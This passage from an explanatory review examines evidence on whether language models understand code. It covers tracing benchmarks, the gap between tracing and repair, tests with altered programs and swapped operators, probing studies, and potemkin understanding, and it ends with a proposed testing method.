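| Short output | What the program prints for 00110 | 9 |
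| Long output | What it prints for the long input | 251502 |
| State inside the loop | `ans`, `cnt1` and `dp1` after 501 of the 1,002 passes | 63250, 500, 500 |
| State after the loop | The same three values after the last pass | 251502, 2, 2 |

For the two state tasks, the researchers add a few lines that print the values and stop the program at that point.

### Scores with reasoning on and off

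The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, and three models from Chinese developers. They ran three of the four both with a high level of reasoning and with reasoning off. Each model answered each question once, in a fresh session. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model and reasoning | Short output | Long output | State inside the loop | State after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
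| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" means the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI offers, which may still allow a little reasoning. In that setting, 47 of its 1,600 requests got no reply. The table leaves them out, but counting them as wrong would lower each score by less than a point.

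Turning reasoning on raised the three models' overall scores by 33 to 55 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% without reasoning, answered 65.5% of the same questions correctly when it could write out the steps, so the lower score does not show that it fails to understand loops.

The NetworkX routine was too hard for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of its 120 questions correctly, and the other six settings answered none. All 30 of these cases use the same routine, so the results provide little evidence about library code in general.

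The benchmark has no scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists among the releases of September and October 2026. The benchmark includes no other Claude or Gemini models either, and nobody appears to have published later scores. The 63.5% therefore comes from an earlier 2026 model, and the best current models may well do better.

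### Why the drops do not isolate trace length

The researchers say their results do not show a model gradually losing track as the trace gets longer, although the top row of the table can be read that way.

The long inputs are harder. The two output tasks use the same code, so the researchers could compare them case by case. On the Python programs, the four high-reasoning settings got the short input right and the long one wrong 339 times, while the reverse happened only 26 times. But a longer input can also send the program into branches that the short one never reaches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. In the example, the answer grows from one digit to six.

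The state tasks also use altered code, unlike the output tasks, and require several values at once in a fixed format. In the example, the state after the loop contains the number the program prints plus two more values. A model could therefore predict the long output correctly and still fail this task.

In a later analysis, the researchers compared predictions within the same task, adjusting for the model and for how much data the program held in memory. Each doubling of the trace length was associated with about 5% higher odds of an error, with a 95% interval from 1% lower to 11% higher. When they added a third, closely related measure, the estimate for length rose to about 20%, so the analysis does not settle how trace length relates to errors.

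The complexity of the code doesn't predict errors any better. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila, 2026), DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an older model that had to answer without reasoning, scored 93.5% on simple functions and 52.8% on complex ones. But the October benchmark showed no consistent link between errors and the number of paths through a program. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, which tested reasoning models, the programs that caused errors had slightly fewer paths on average than the others.

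A model may also reach the answer without carrying out every step. In the example, the first repetition of 01 adds 2 to `ans`, the second adds 4, the third adds 6, and so on, so the total after 501 repetitions is 501 × 502, or 251,502. Someone who notices this needs one multiplication instead of 1,002 passes, and arguably understands the program better than someone who works through them all. Both get the same score, and the researchers point out that accuracy cannot show whether a model simulated the run, derived a formula or recognised the algorithm.

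### Better tracing without better repair

If tracing measures the kind of understanding that programming requires, learning to trace better should also make a model better at programming. *CWM* reports a relevant experiment with several versions of a fairly small, 8-billion-parameter model that differed only in the last part of their pretraining. Some versions learned from pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a project. Some also learned from execution traces, and one learned from recorded sessions of coding agents as well.

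| Added training data | Predicting outputs | Predicting inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

The first two columns of scores are from CRUXEval, and the last was measured after a further round of fine-tuning. Adding execution traces raised output prediction by 29 points but made almost no difference to the repair of real software, where the scores of 18.6% and 18.4% differ by one task in 500.

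The model may have learned something narrower than how code works. The traces raised its score by only about 6 points on input prediction, which requires reasoning backwards through the same functions to find an input that produces a given output. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) reviews other work with similar results, including a model that wrote long, accurate traces but improved little at writing programs. One group of researchers suspects that models may learn the format of traces more than the execution behind them.

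Repair may also depend mostly on other things, such as finding the right file and working out what the issue report is asking for, and even a perfect trace sometimes doesn't help. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) describes giving models real traces of faulty programs that models had written. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems, the success rate was 51.7% without a trace, 52.1% with one trace and 50.9% with all the traces. A trace shows what a program does, so it adds nothing for a model that already knows exactly what its program does but has misread the task.

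The models in the *CWM* comparison were small and each solved less than a quarter of the SWE-bench tasks, so their lack of other skills may have hidden a benefit that would appear in a stronger model.

Gu and colleagues found the opposite case in 2024. WizardCoder, a version of Code Llama trained further on material from GPT models, scored 73.2% at writing HumanEval programs, up from 53.7% before that training, but it was not significantly better than Code Llama at predicting outputs. The two skills are still related, since among models without such training, those that wrote better programs also tended to trace better. But either skill can improve a lot without the other, so a poor tracing score is weak evidence about whether a model has the knowledge to write or repair code.

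### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows how to do, from performance, which is how well they do it on a particular occasion. Performance also depends on memory, attention and time. An expert programmer who tried to trace 1,002 passes of a loop mentally would almost certainly make a mistake, but nobody would conclude that the programmer didn't understand the loop.

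Slips add up over a long trace, just as they did over many tests in the self-execution scores. If a model gets each pass right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete five passes without a mistake 99.5% of the time. For 1,002 passes, that falls to 37%, even though the model's knowledge of the program is the same.

If a wrong answer comes from a slip, the model should often recover when given help that teaches it nothing about the program. Rahmani tested this with CWM, the larger model that came out of the same project, on programs that repeatedly shuffled the values of five variables. CWM normally traces a program by writing out each line, followed by the values of the variables after it runs. Its accuracy collapsed on programs of more than 64 shuffles. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, CWM still had the right values 90% of the time after 128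 shuffles. It could work out what each line did, and most of its failures came from writing down the wrong line. That is a failure in tracing, but a different one from misunderstanding what an assignment does.

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* includes a similar test of miscalculations. The researchers took 439 wrong answers, gave each model the correct part of its reasoning and the correct value for what it had miscalculated, and asked it to continue. This fixed 258 of the answers. The researchers do not report how many the models would have fixed by trying again without this help. Some of the remaining answers contained a separate mistake about a loop or branch, and in others the model did not use the corrected value properly.

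Explaining the idea behind a program seems to help less. In a small pilot for the October benchmark, researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct rule for how a program's values develop, such as a recurrence. Over 36 attempts at 12 hard programs, it gave 26 right answers with the rule and 24 without. In a second version that asked for an explanation, it gave 24 either way. Some of the explanations stated the rule correctly but then contained errors of performance, in arithmetic or copying. The pilot is far too small to settle anything.

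Trace length cannot explain all of CWM's failures. On short programs that apply five operations to a string, CWM got only 25% right, but it got all 70 test programs right when the five operations were on numbers, lists and other types of data. Rahmani attributes the string errors to the model reading tokens instead of single characters. In one case, the text was `BaB` with a space before and after it, and CWM reported finding a *B* with a space on each side, although each *B* has a space on only one side.

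*CTE-Bench* (2026) also suggests that accumulated mistakes are only part of the problem. It tests whether models can predict how a change would affect the later responses of a software service that keeps a record of earlier requests. Four current models scored between 23% and 33% when they relied on their own earlier predictions. When given the correct earlier responses, they scored between 54% and 62%, still making many errors that earlier mistakes cannot explain.

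So GPT-5.6 Sol's 146 failures on the state after the loop are poor evidence of missing understanding. Its 28 failures on the short outputs are more likely to reflect it, although "short" only means shorter than the other input, so some of those runs may still be long. The benchmark cannot show which failures come from misunderstanding, because it has only one answer per question and a consistent misunderstanding looks the same as a single slip. The researchers also could not tell whether a model had run out of room before finishing.

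### When a model can run the code and when it cannot

Programmers usually run a program to find out what it prints, and so do coding agents. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, examined 7,745 recorded attempts at SWE-bench tasks and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. Failing to predict a program's state after a thousand passes through a loop matters little for an agent that can run the code, much as failing to multiply two long numbers by hand matters little for a person with a calculator.

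Lin and colleagues then told agents not to run tests or project scripts, and did not install the software the projects need. On 200 tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 solved only 1.25 percentage points fewer than they did without these restrictions, a difference that was not statistically significant. These agents could evidently repair software by reading it, which rarely requires working out the exact values a long run would produce.

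The models may also have remembered some of the fixes, which have been public for years. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose training data ends before SWE-bench Verified appeared. It solved 10% of the tasks with or without running code. But a score that low can't drop by much, and the model may still have seen the original fixes in training, since they are older than the benchmark.

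An agent that can run code still needs understanding, because it has to choose what to run and judge whether the result is right. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed attempts had passed the checks the agents ran themselves.

Running code is sometimes impractical or unsafe. A large project needs the right version of its language and of every package it depends on, and a full set of tests can take hours. A security reviewer may have to work out what a suspicious script does before anyone runs it, and the same is true of a command that might delete a company's customer records.

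Running a program also cannot always show whether it will stop, since a program that is still running might finish later. *CWM* reports a test of whether the CWM model can predict this for 230 small programs, half of which never stop on some input. The model classified 94% of them correctly when it could reason first, but only 37% when it had to answer directly. Showing that a program stops on every input requires a general argument about the code, which no single trace can provide, however long.

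A wrong prediction does the same harm to the reviewer with the suspicious script whether the model made a slip or misunderstood the code. But more reasoning, a calculator or a second attempt will often catch a slip, while a model that has misunderstood a line is likely to misread it again.

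## Telling pattern matching from reading the code

A model that understands a program can still answer a question about it wrongly because of a slip. A model can also answer correctly by pattern matching, using the task description or the program's resemblance to one of the many it has learned from. This is the chief objection to judging a model by its answers. Even a keystone question, which people answer correctly only if they understand the concept, proves little about a model that can get the answer by pattern matching.

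### Outputs that follow from the task

The objection is strongest when the model has to predict the output of a passing program, because it can usually do so from the task description alone.

*DuET* (2026) describes a method for predicting a test's expected output from only a task description and an input, without using the program being tested. A model writes pseudocode for the task and traces it, ordinary software runs a version translated into real code, and the method takes a vote over the results.

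Questions about the inside of a program are harder to answer from the task description, which doesn't mention a variable called `total`. But most functions that average a list keep a running sum that starts at 0 and loop once for each item, so someone who has seen a lot of them could guess many of the answers without reading the code. Both shortcuts were available in the 2024 study, because Lehtinen and colleagues put the task description at the start of every chat, but GPT-3.5 still often traced variables wrongly.

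A question about an altered program, one that behaves differently from the familiar or specified version, can show whether the answerer has read the code. With `>=` on line 5, the averaging function returns 10/3 for [4, 0, 6], although the task calls for 5. Someone who answers 10/3 has almost certainly taken the changed condition into account, while someone who answers 5 has probably relied on the task or on the usual version of the function. An answer such as 4 looks more like a slip.

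An answer of 5 doesn't prove that the answerer never reads code. A programmer can misread `>=` as `>`. Another might notice the fault but answer 5 anyway, thinking the question is about what the function should return. The question therefore has to make clear that the code may be wrong and that the correct answer is what the function actually returns.

### Beginners who trusted the description

People take this shortcut too. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students at Northeastern University who had taken one introductory Python course. In each of five tasks, students first read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then saw a function written by the model Code Llama and predicted its output for the same inputs in a different order. Half of the functions were faulty, and the instructions warned students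 that the code might not match the description.

One task was to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. For "cat" and "dog", the result should be "god" and "tac". One faulty version reverses the words again after sorting them, so it returns "dog" and "cat".

Students predicted all three outputs correctly in 59% of tasks when working from the description, but in only 33% when working from the code. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same output for the description and the code at least once when the code returned something else. Only three students said they had assumed the code would work as described.

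The figure of 29 is less dramatic than it sounds, because each student made 15 predictions about code and needed only one such answer to be counted. It may also include students who misunderstood a description and then gave the same wrong output for a correct function. And 18 students said some Python features were unfamiliar, such as `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word. A student who can't read a line has little besides the description to use, so giving the described output may be a sensible guess.

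Half of the students said they had thought a function was wrong but could not predict what it would return. A wrong answer about an altered program therefore doesn't show that whoever gave it missed the change.

### Faulty programs that look right

Models have made the same mistake even without a description. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected faulty programs that models had written themselves and that passed a weak check, such as 10% of the tests for a HumanEval problem. They removed the problem statement, left out cases with complex arithmetic, and asked models to predict the programs' outputs.

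All the models did much worse when a faulty program's output differed from the correct program's. Models other than GPT-4 frequently gave the correct program's output, sometimes more often than the faulty program's. GPT-4 also made this mistake, but much less often. The program text alone was evidently enough to suggest what the function was supposed to do, so leaving out the description does not prevent a model from guessing the output from the function's purpose.

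These models also did no worse on their own faulty programs than on other models' faulty programs. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who questions a model about its own code, though the models are now more than two years old.

By contrast, *FM-Agent* (2026) gives a newer example of a model following the code closely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, predicted the results of small code fragments correctly in 438 of 444 cases. It also wrote a specification for a faulty function from a C compiler that Anthropic had produced using Claude Code. The function is meant to recognise C keywords, but it rejects any that do not begin with one of 16 characters. Claude Code followed the code so closely that it included this restriction in the specification as if it were intended. An answer based on general knowledge of C would have covered all the keywords.

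### Swapping the operators

A researcher can also change the language instead of the program. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave models a program in a small C-like language, along with the language's grammar and a numbered list of formal rules. One rule states that dividing by zero stops the program with an error. The model had to predict whether the program would run successfully and, if not, which rule it broke. An answer counted as correct only if the rule was also correct.

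The researchers started with 491 working programs. From each they made five faulty ones, with a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, an undeclared variable, or a `break` or `continue` command outside a loop. That gave 2,946 programs in all, which they presented under three sets of rules:

- Under the standard rules, every symbol has its usual meaning.
- Under the swapped rules, familiar operators trade meanings. The `+` sign means subtraction and `*` means division, and the comparison signs trade places too. The researchers rewrote the programs to match, so that a division by zero appears as `3045 * 0`.
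- Under the new-symbol rules, unfamiliar symbols such as a star replace the operators and keywords, and only the rules explain what they mean.

The models were open and had 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how a frontier model would do. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over three runs, for the shortest group of programs (written by people, with a median of 19 lines) and the longest (generated at random, with a median of 786). "With steps" means the model wrote out its reasoning, which DeepSeek-Qwen always does.

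| Model | Short: standard | Short: swapped | Short: new symbols | Long: standard | Long: swapped | Long: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 | 89 | 58 | 68 |
| Ministral 3 14B, with steps | 99 | 79 | 91 | 88 | 54 | 66 |
| Ministral 3 14B, direct | 90 | 75 | 32 | 65 | 37 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with steps | 99 | 81 | 72 | 73 | 48 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, direct | 70 | 57 | 39 | 51 | 26 | 28 |
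| Random guessing | 18 | 18 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 16 |

These figures are for the coarser of two versions of the rules. The finer version, which breaks each calculation into smaller steps, gave similar results for the three strongest models on short programs.

On the short programs, the fall from 99% to about 79% under the swapped rules is about as large as it would be if the models mostly ignored the swap. Of the six versions of each program, only the one with a division by zero contains an error that directly involves a swapped symbol. The remainder sign, `break` and `continue` all keep their usual meanings. A model that read every operator in the usual way, and made no other mistakes, would therefore get about five programs in six right, or 83%, though it might lose a few more where a swapped comparison changes which lines run. The three strongest models scored between 77% and 81%.

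Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swapped rules, and that the most common mistake of DeepSeek-Qwen and Qwen2.5-Coder on short programs was to accept a faulty program as valid. Both findings fit a model treating `3045 * 0` as a harmless multiplication. They conclude that models rely on what they learned in training instead of applying the rules they are given.

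*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used a more sensitive task. It asked 11 models for the final values of a program's variables. Swapping almost any operator can change those values, so a model that ignores the changed rules is more likely to give a wrong answer. Accuracy reached 90% under the standard rules and fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points under changed rules and on more complex programs.

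### Whether strange rules test understanding

One reply is that such experiments test how well a model follows odd instructions more than how well it understands code. An experienced C programmer who had to read `+` as minus would probably make mistakes too. Marinov and colleagues compare the models only with random guessing, so their results don't show how many mistakes programmers would make.

The new symbols help to separate the two explanations because they have no familiar meaning to interfere with the rules. DeepSeek-Qwen scored 98% with them on short programs, so it could look up and apply unfamiliar rules. Its difficulty was with symbols it already associated with something else. Ministral's results show this even more clearly. Writing out its steps raised its score from 32% to 91% with the new symbols, but only from 75% to 79% with the swapped ones. Qwen2.5-Coder, by contrast, did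 worse with the new symbols than with the swapped ones even when it wrote out its steps, so a general difficulty with unfamiliar rules could explain much of its result.

Strict marking accounts for a small part of the failures. On one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen correctly recognized that the code took a remainder after division by zero, but it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, which counted as wrong. Across all the rule sets, the three strongest models each made between 661 and 1,028 mistakes on the short programs, of which between 63 and 169 were citations of the wrong rule.

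Another reply is that human experts also slow down when code looks strange. But given enough time, most programmers could presumably still apply a swapped rule to a 19-line program. The strongest models got about a fifth of the short programs wrong even when they wrote out their steps, which also gives them extra time.

Models and people may not find the same code difficult. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Mächtle, Serr and colleagues, 2026), models judged whether a given output was correct for a program and an input, and the best of them, GPT-OSS 120B, was right 96% of the time. The researchers then tried to predict which cases each model would get right. Predictions based on about 300 conventional measures, such as code length and the number of branches, were little better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.63 after the researchers discarded the least useful measures. A small model trained on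 the raw code reached 0.86, so the failures followed patterns that the usual measures of complexity largely miss. But those measures are only a rough guide to what people find hard, and no people did the task.

The averaging function with `>=` avoids most of this dispute because it follows the ordinary rules of Python, and the answerer only has to notice what line 5 contains.

### Changing the names and keeping the behaviour

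A researcher can also remove the clues that invite pattern matching without changing what the program does. The right answer stays the same, so a model that worked only from the code's behaviour would do equally well. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Names Disappear* by replacing the names of variables, functions and classes. In a first experiment on predicting outputs, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench programs and from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval, a collection of Python classes.

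Le and colleagues argue that names help models retrieve patterns they have memorised. Names carry information for people too, and a misleading one, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers, would slow down most readers. Scores are also fairly high without names, so although names evidently helped with some answers, most of the right answers did not depend on them.

Names matter more for questions about purpose. When GPT-4o was shown a class that implements the game Minesweeper, it described the game and its winning conditions. Without the names, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. That description may still be accurate. The names conveyed much of the code's purpose, so a model that fails to state the purpose without them has not necessarily misread the code.

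*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) also finds that renaming identifiers can change a model's conclusions about code even when the code works exactly as before. It calls this a "reliability tension" and doesn't take it as proof of a flaw in how the models are built, since names are useful evidence but aren't guaranteed to be accurate.

*Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) reports much larger effects, but they are hard to interpret. The researchers rewrote programs in five ways that preserve behaviour. One was a form of loop unrolling, in which they took the last pass or two out of a loop and wrote them separately after it. In a later version of the study, GPT-5.2 predicted the right output for 97% of the original LiveCodeBench programs but only 29% after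 unrolling, and Gemini 3 fell from 100% to 30%.

These percentages count distinct programs, and the researchers could make an edit only where a program had something suitable to change. For example, a program without a suitable loop has no unrolled version. If such programs still count in the total, they lower the score whatever the model does, which might explain why two strong models scored so closely. Where an edit was possible, the researchers made up to two versions of each program. Having two chances to be right might also explain why renaming variables appeared to improve most models' scores.

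In the same study, experts read the models' explanations for every correct prediction on LiveCodeBench and judged whether they described the program's execution accurately. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, only 0.2% of correct predictions came with flawed reasoning, compared with 55% for Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 3% to 50% for the small models trained for code.

So the objection applies strongly to small models and much less to the two strongest ones, at least on these programs, which they may have seen in training. The marking was not perfect, because the paper presents at least one faulty explanation as sound reasoning. In that example, a function checks whether "a" is made up of the first letters of "an" and "apple". A small model first said yes. After being told this was wrong, it answered correctly but explained that the first letters are "an", when they are "aa".

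### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can examine a model's internal states instead of relying on what it writes. Chen and colleagues, discussed earlier, compared pairs of short programs that do the same calculation, one using a loop and the other with every step written out in order. They generated the programs with random names and gave no task description, so a model had little chance of recalling a familiar program. It had to answer with a single digit, without writing any steps.

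In the 7-billion-parameter model studied most closely, a probe could read the right answer at about the same depth whether the code used a loop or wrote the steps out. But the answer more often reached a form that the model's remaining layers could use when the code used a loop.

The researchers then looked at pairs in which every step changed two variables. They recorded one component's output in two late layers while the model read the loop, then copied it into the same layers while the model read the written-out version. This corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers, while copying from a randomly chosen program corrected none.

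A model whose calculation didn't depend on the wording would treat both forms alike, so this is evidence that surface form matters even when there is nothing familiar to recall. But a model that gives a wrong answer may still have worked something out, because the right answer was often present and the model failed to use it. A probe cannot show how that answer got there. The programs were short, and the results may not carry over to models that write out their reasoning.

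An older experiment gives stronger evidence that models can represent what a program does. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) describes a language model trained on programs that steer a robot. A probe could read the state of the running program from the model's internal states. But the model might have stored only the program's text, and the probe might have been interpreting it. To check this, the researchers changed what the commands meant, so that "turn right" might move the robot forward, and tested whether a probe could read the program states that would result. If the probe had been interpreting the text, it should have done about as well with the new meanings. It did significantly worse, so the model had apparently represented the effects of the commands.

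Neither experiment used a frontier model. Together they suggest that a single model can partly read the code and partly match patterns.

### How much a right answer is worth

A short calculation shows why the choice of program matters so much. Suppose that a model either understands a program or relies on a shortcut. A right answer changes the odds between these two possibilities as follows:

odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of a right answer with understanding ÷ chance of a right answer with the shortcut)

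The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a model that understands a passing program answers an ordinary question about it correctly 95% of the time, and a model with a good shortcut does so 85% of the time. The ratio for a correct answer is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. Someone who began with a 50% chance that the model understands should move to only 53% after seeing a correct answer.

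With an altered program, understanding might give the right answer 90% of the time, a little less than before because the change is easy to overlook. The shortcut might give the right answer only 30% of the time. The ratio is now 3, so a right answer raises the 50% to 75%. It would take about ten right answers to ordinary questions to provide as much evidence as one right answer about an altered program. Even this estimate assumes that the answers are independent, but a shortcut that works for one ordinary question will probably work for the next.

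A wrong answer to an easy question can be informative even when a right answer provides almost no evidence. On the ordinary question, the model with understanding is wrong 5% of the time and the model with the shortcut 15% of the time, so a wrong answer lowers the chance of understanding from 50% to 25%. A wrong answer on the altered program lowers it to 12.5%.

The benefit shrinks if the alteration is too strange. If a model that understands ordinary code gets only half of the answers right under swapped operators, while the shortcut still succeeds 30% of the time, the ratio of their success rates falls from 3 to about 1.7. The best alteration is easy for a careful reader to handle but makes the shortcut fail.

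### A test that separates the two

These results suggest how to test whether a model reads its own code. The model first writes solutions to a set of tasks, and the tester keeps those that pass. Other models' solutions to the same tasks serve as a comparison, since models have tended to trace their own code a little better. The tester then makes several versions of each program and chooses inputs for them. For the averaging function, the set might look like this:

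| Version | Input | Result the task calls for | Result of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [4, 0, 6] | 5 | 5 |
| Neutral names, same behaviour | [4, 0, 6] | 5 | 5 |
| `>=` on line 5 | [4, -2, 6] | 5 | 5 |
| `>=` on line 5 | [4, 0, 6] | 5 | 10/3 |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows. The code is identical and the lists are equally long, so a model that is right on [4, -2, 6] and wrong on [4, 0, 6] is probably not just having trouble with tracing. The tester should record each wrong answer. If it is the answer the task calls for, it points to pattern matching, and any other value points to a slip. Comparing the first two rows shows how much the model depends on names.

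The inputs should be new, because a model may have memorized published examples and their outputs, and short, so that a long calculation doesn't cause slips. The tester should ask each question in a new chat, with no way to run the code, and repeat it several times to see whether a mistake recurs. Asking some questions with the task description and some without it would show how much the description biases the answers towards what the program should do rather than what it does.

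The tester should also ask for intermediate values, such as `total` and `count` after the loop. In the altered function these are 10 and 3 for [4, 0, 6]. A model that answers 10/3 but gives `count` as 2 has contradicted itself, since the function divides `total` by `count`. For a yes-or-no question, the tester can create a plausible wrong option using a method from Mächtle and colleagues, which takes an output that the same program produces for a different input.

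The tester should leave some programs unaltered, or a model could do well simply by expecting every program to be altered. The tester can also include the model's own failed attempts, as Gu and colleagues did. These programs are faulty without any alteration, but a model that misread the task when it wrote one may misread its code in the same way. Students could also answer the same questions about programs they have written, which would show how much of the difficulty with altered code is specific to models.

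## Correct explanations alongside incorrect use

A right answer about an altered program is good evidence that a model has read that program, but examiners usually want to conclude more. When a student correctly answers a few well-chosen questions about loops, the teacher concludes that the student understands loops in general. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked whether a few right answers justify the same conclusion about a language model. They found that models explained concepts correctly and then failed to use them, the reverse of the students who wrote working programs they could not explain.

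### Why a short exam works for people

People could misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but only a few occur in practice. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An exam can be short because it only has to rule out the misunderstandings people actually have.

Python's `range` can serve as an example. `range(2, 5)` produces 2, 3 and 4, because it starts at the first number and stops before the second. Suppose, for illustration, that people only ever misread it in three ways:

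| Reading | `range(0, 5)` | `range(2, 5)` |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Includes the second number | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Leaves out both numbers | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Takes the second number as how many to produce | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Asking about `range(0, 5)` would not catch the last misreading, but asking about `range(2, 5)` catches all three. The second is therefore a keystone question, which nobody who misunderstands the concept would answer correctly.

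Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. Let *X* be the set of statements about a concept, such as "`range(2, 5)` produces 2, 3 and 4". An interpretation *f* labels each statement valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people may hold. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of statements such that if *f* belongs to *H* and agrees with *f*\* on every statement in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

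This guarantee covers only interpretations in *H*. A model might interpret `range` correctly for the small numbers common in programming tutorials but wrongly include the second number when both are large. Hardly any person would follow such a rule, so exams for people don't need to test for it, and the model would pass. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the Potemkin story, and calls each question the model would get wrong a potemkin.

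According to the paper, keystones are valid for models if models and people can hold the same set of interpretations. But it is enough that every misunderstanding a model may have is also a human one or leads to a wrong answer somewhere in *S*. An exam can catch a very strange misunderstanding if it happens to include the right question, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Exam scores are still meaningful under this argument. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions drawn in the same way, but it is doubtful whether that score predicts how well the model does on different tasks.

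Questions about learners' code rely on the same assumption, because teachers design them around students' mistakes. In the 2024 study, most of GPT-4's errors were not typical of people, which suggests that the assumption fails for models. But those errors produced wrong answers, so the questions still revealed them. A misunderstanding that leaves every answer right would be more worrying. Test sets have a similar problem, because Budd and colleagues assume a competent author, which limits the wrong programs that the tests have to rule out.

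### Defining a concept and then using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins using 32 concepts, none from programming: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku; 9 concepts from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models each defined every concept, and the researchers marked 94.2% of the 224 definitions as correct.

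After a model defined a concept correctly, it had to use the concept. In the classification task, it said whether an example was an instance of the concept. In the generation task, it wrote an instance under constraints, such as one about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity". In the editing task, it changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. The table shows how often the models failed.

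| Model | Classifying, as reported | Classifying, wrong | Generating, wrong | Editing, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
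| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The first two columns show the same result in two forms. The researchers doubled the error rate on the yes-or-no classification questions because a model that guessed would get half of them wrong. A score of 1 therefore means the model did no better than guessing. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, the doubled rate estimates how often it guesses. For example, a model that knew 45% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 0.55.

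The researchers did not double the other two rates, for generating and editing. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger. It halves all three rates to undo the doubling, so its figures for generating and editing are half what they should be.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, acknowledged that it didn't.

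### Difficulty, marking and newer models

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human would give this combination of answers. That may be true of the rhyme, but it is doubtful for definitions in general. Students memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them, as the LessWrong critique points out. Perkins and Martin's inert knowledge, which students have but do not use, is similar.

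If people can define a concept without being able to use it, a definition is not a keystone in the paper's sense, and the experiment does not show that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do. It still shows that a model's correct definition is weak evidence that the model can use the concept. Nobody gave the same tasks to people, so we cannot tell whether a person's definition would be better evidence.

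The researchers anticipated part of this objection and simulated longer exams, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. They then counted a concept as understood if the model answered ten further questions. Longer exams produced only modest gains. But if all ten answers must be right, even a model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time will succeed only about 35% of the time.

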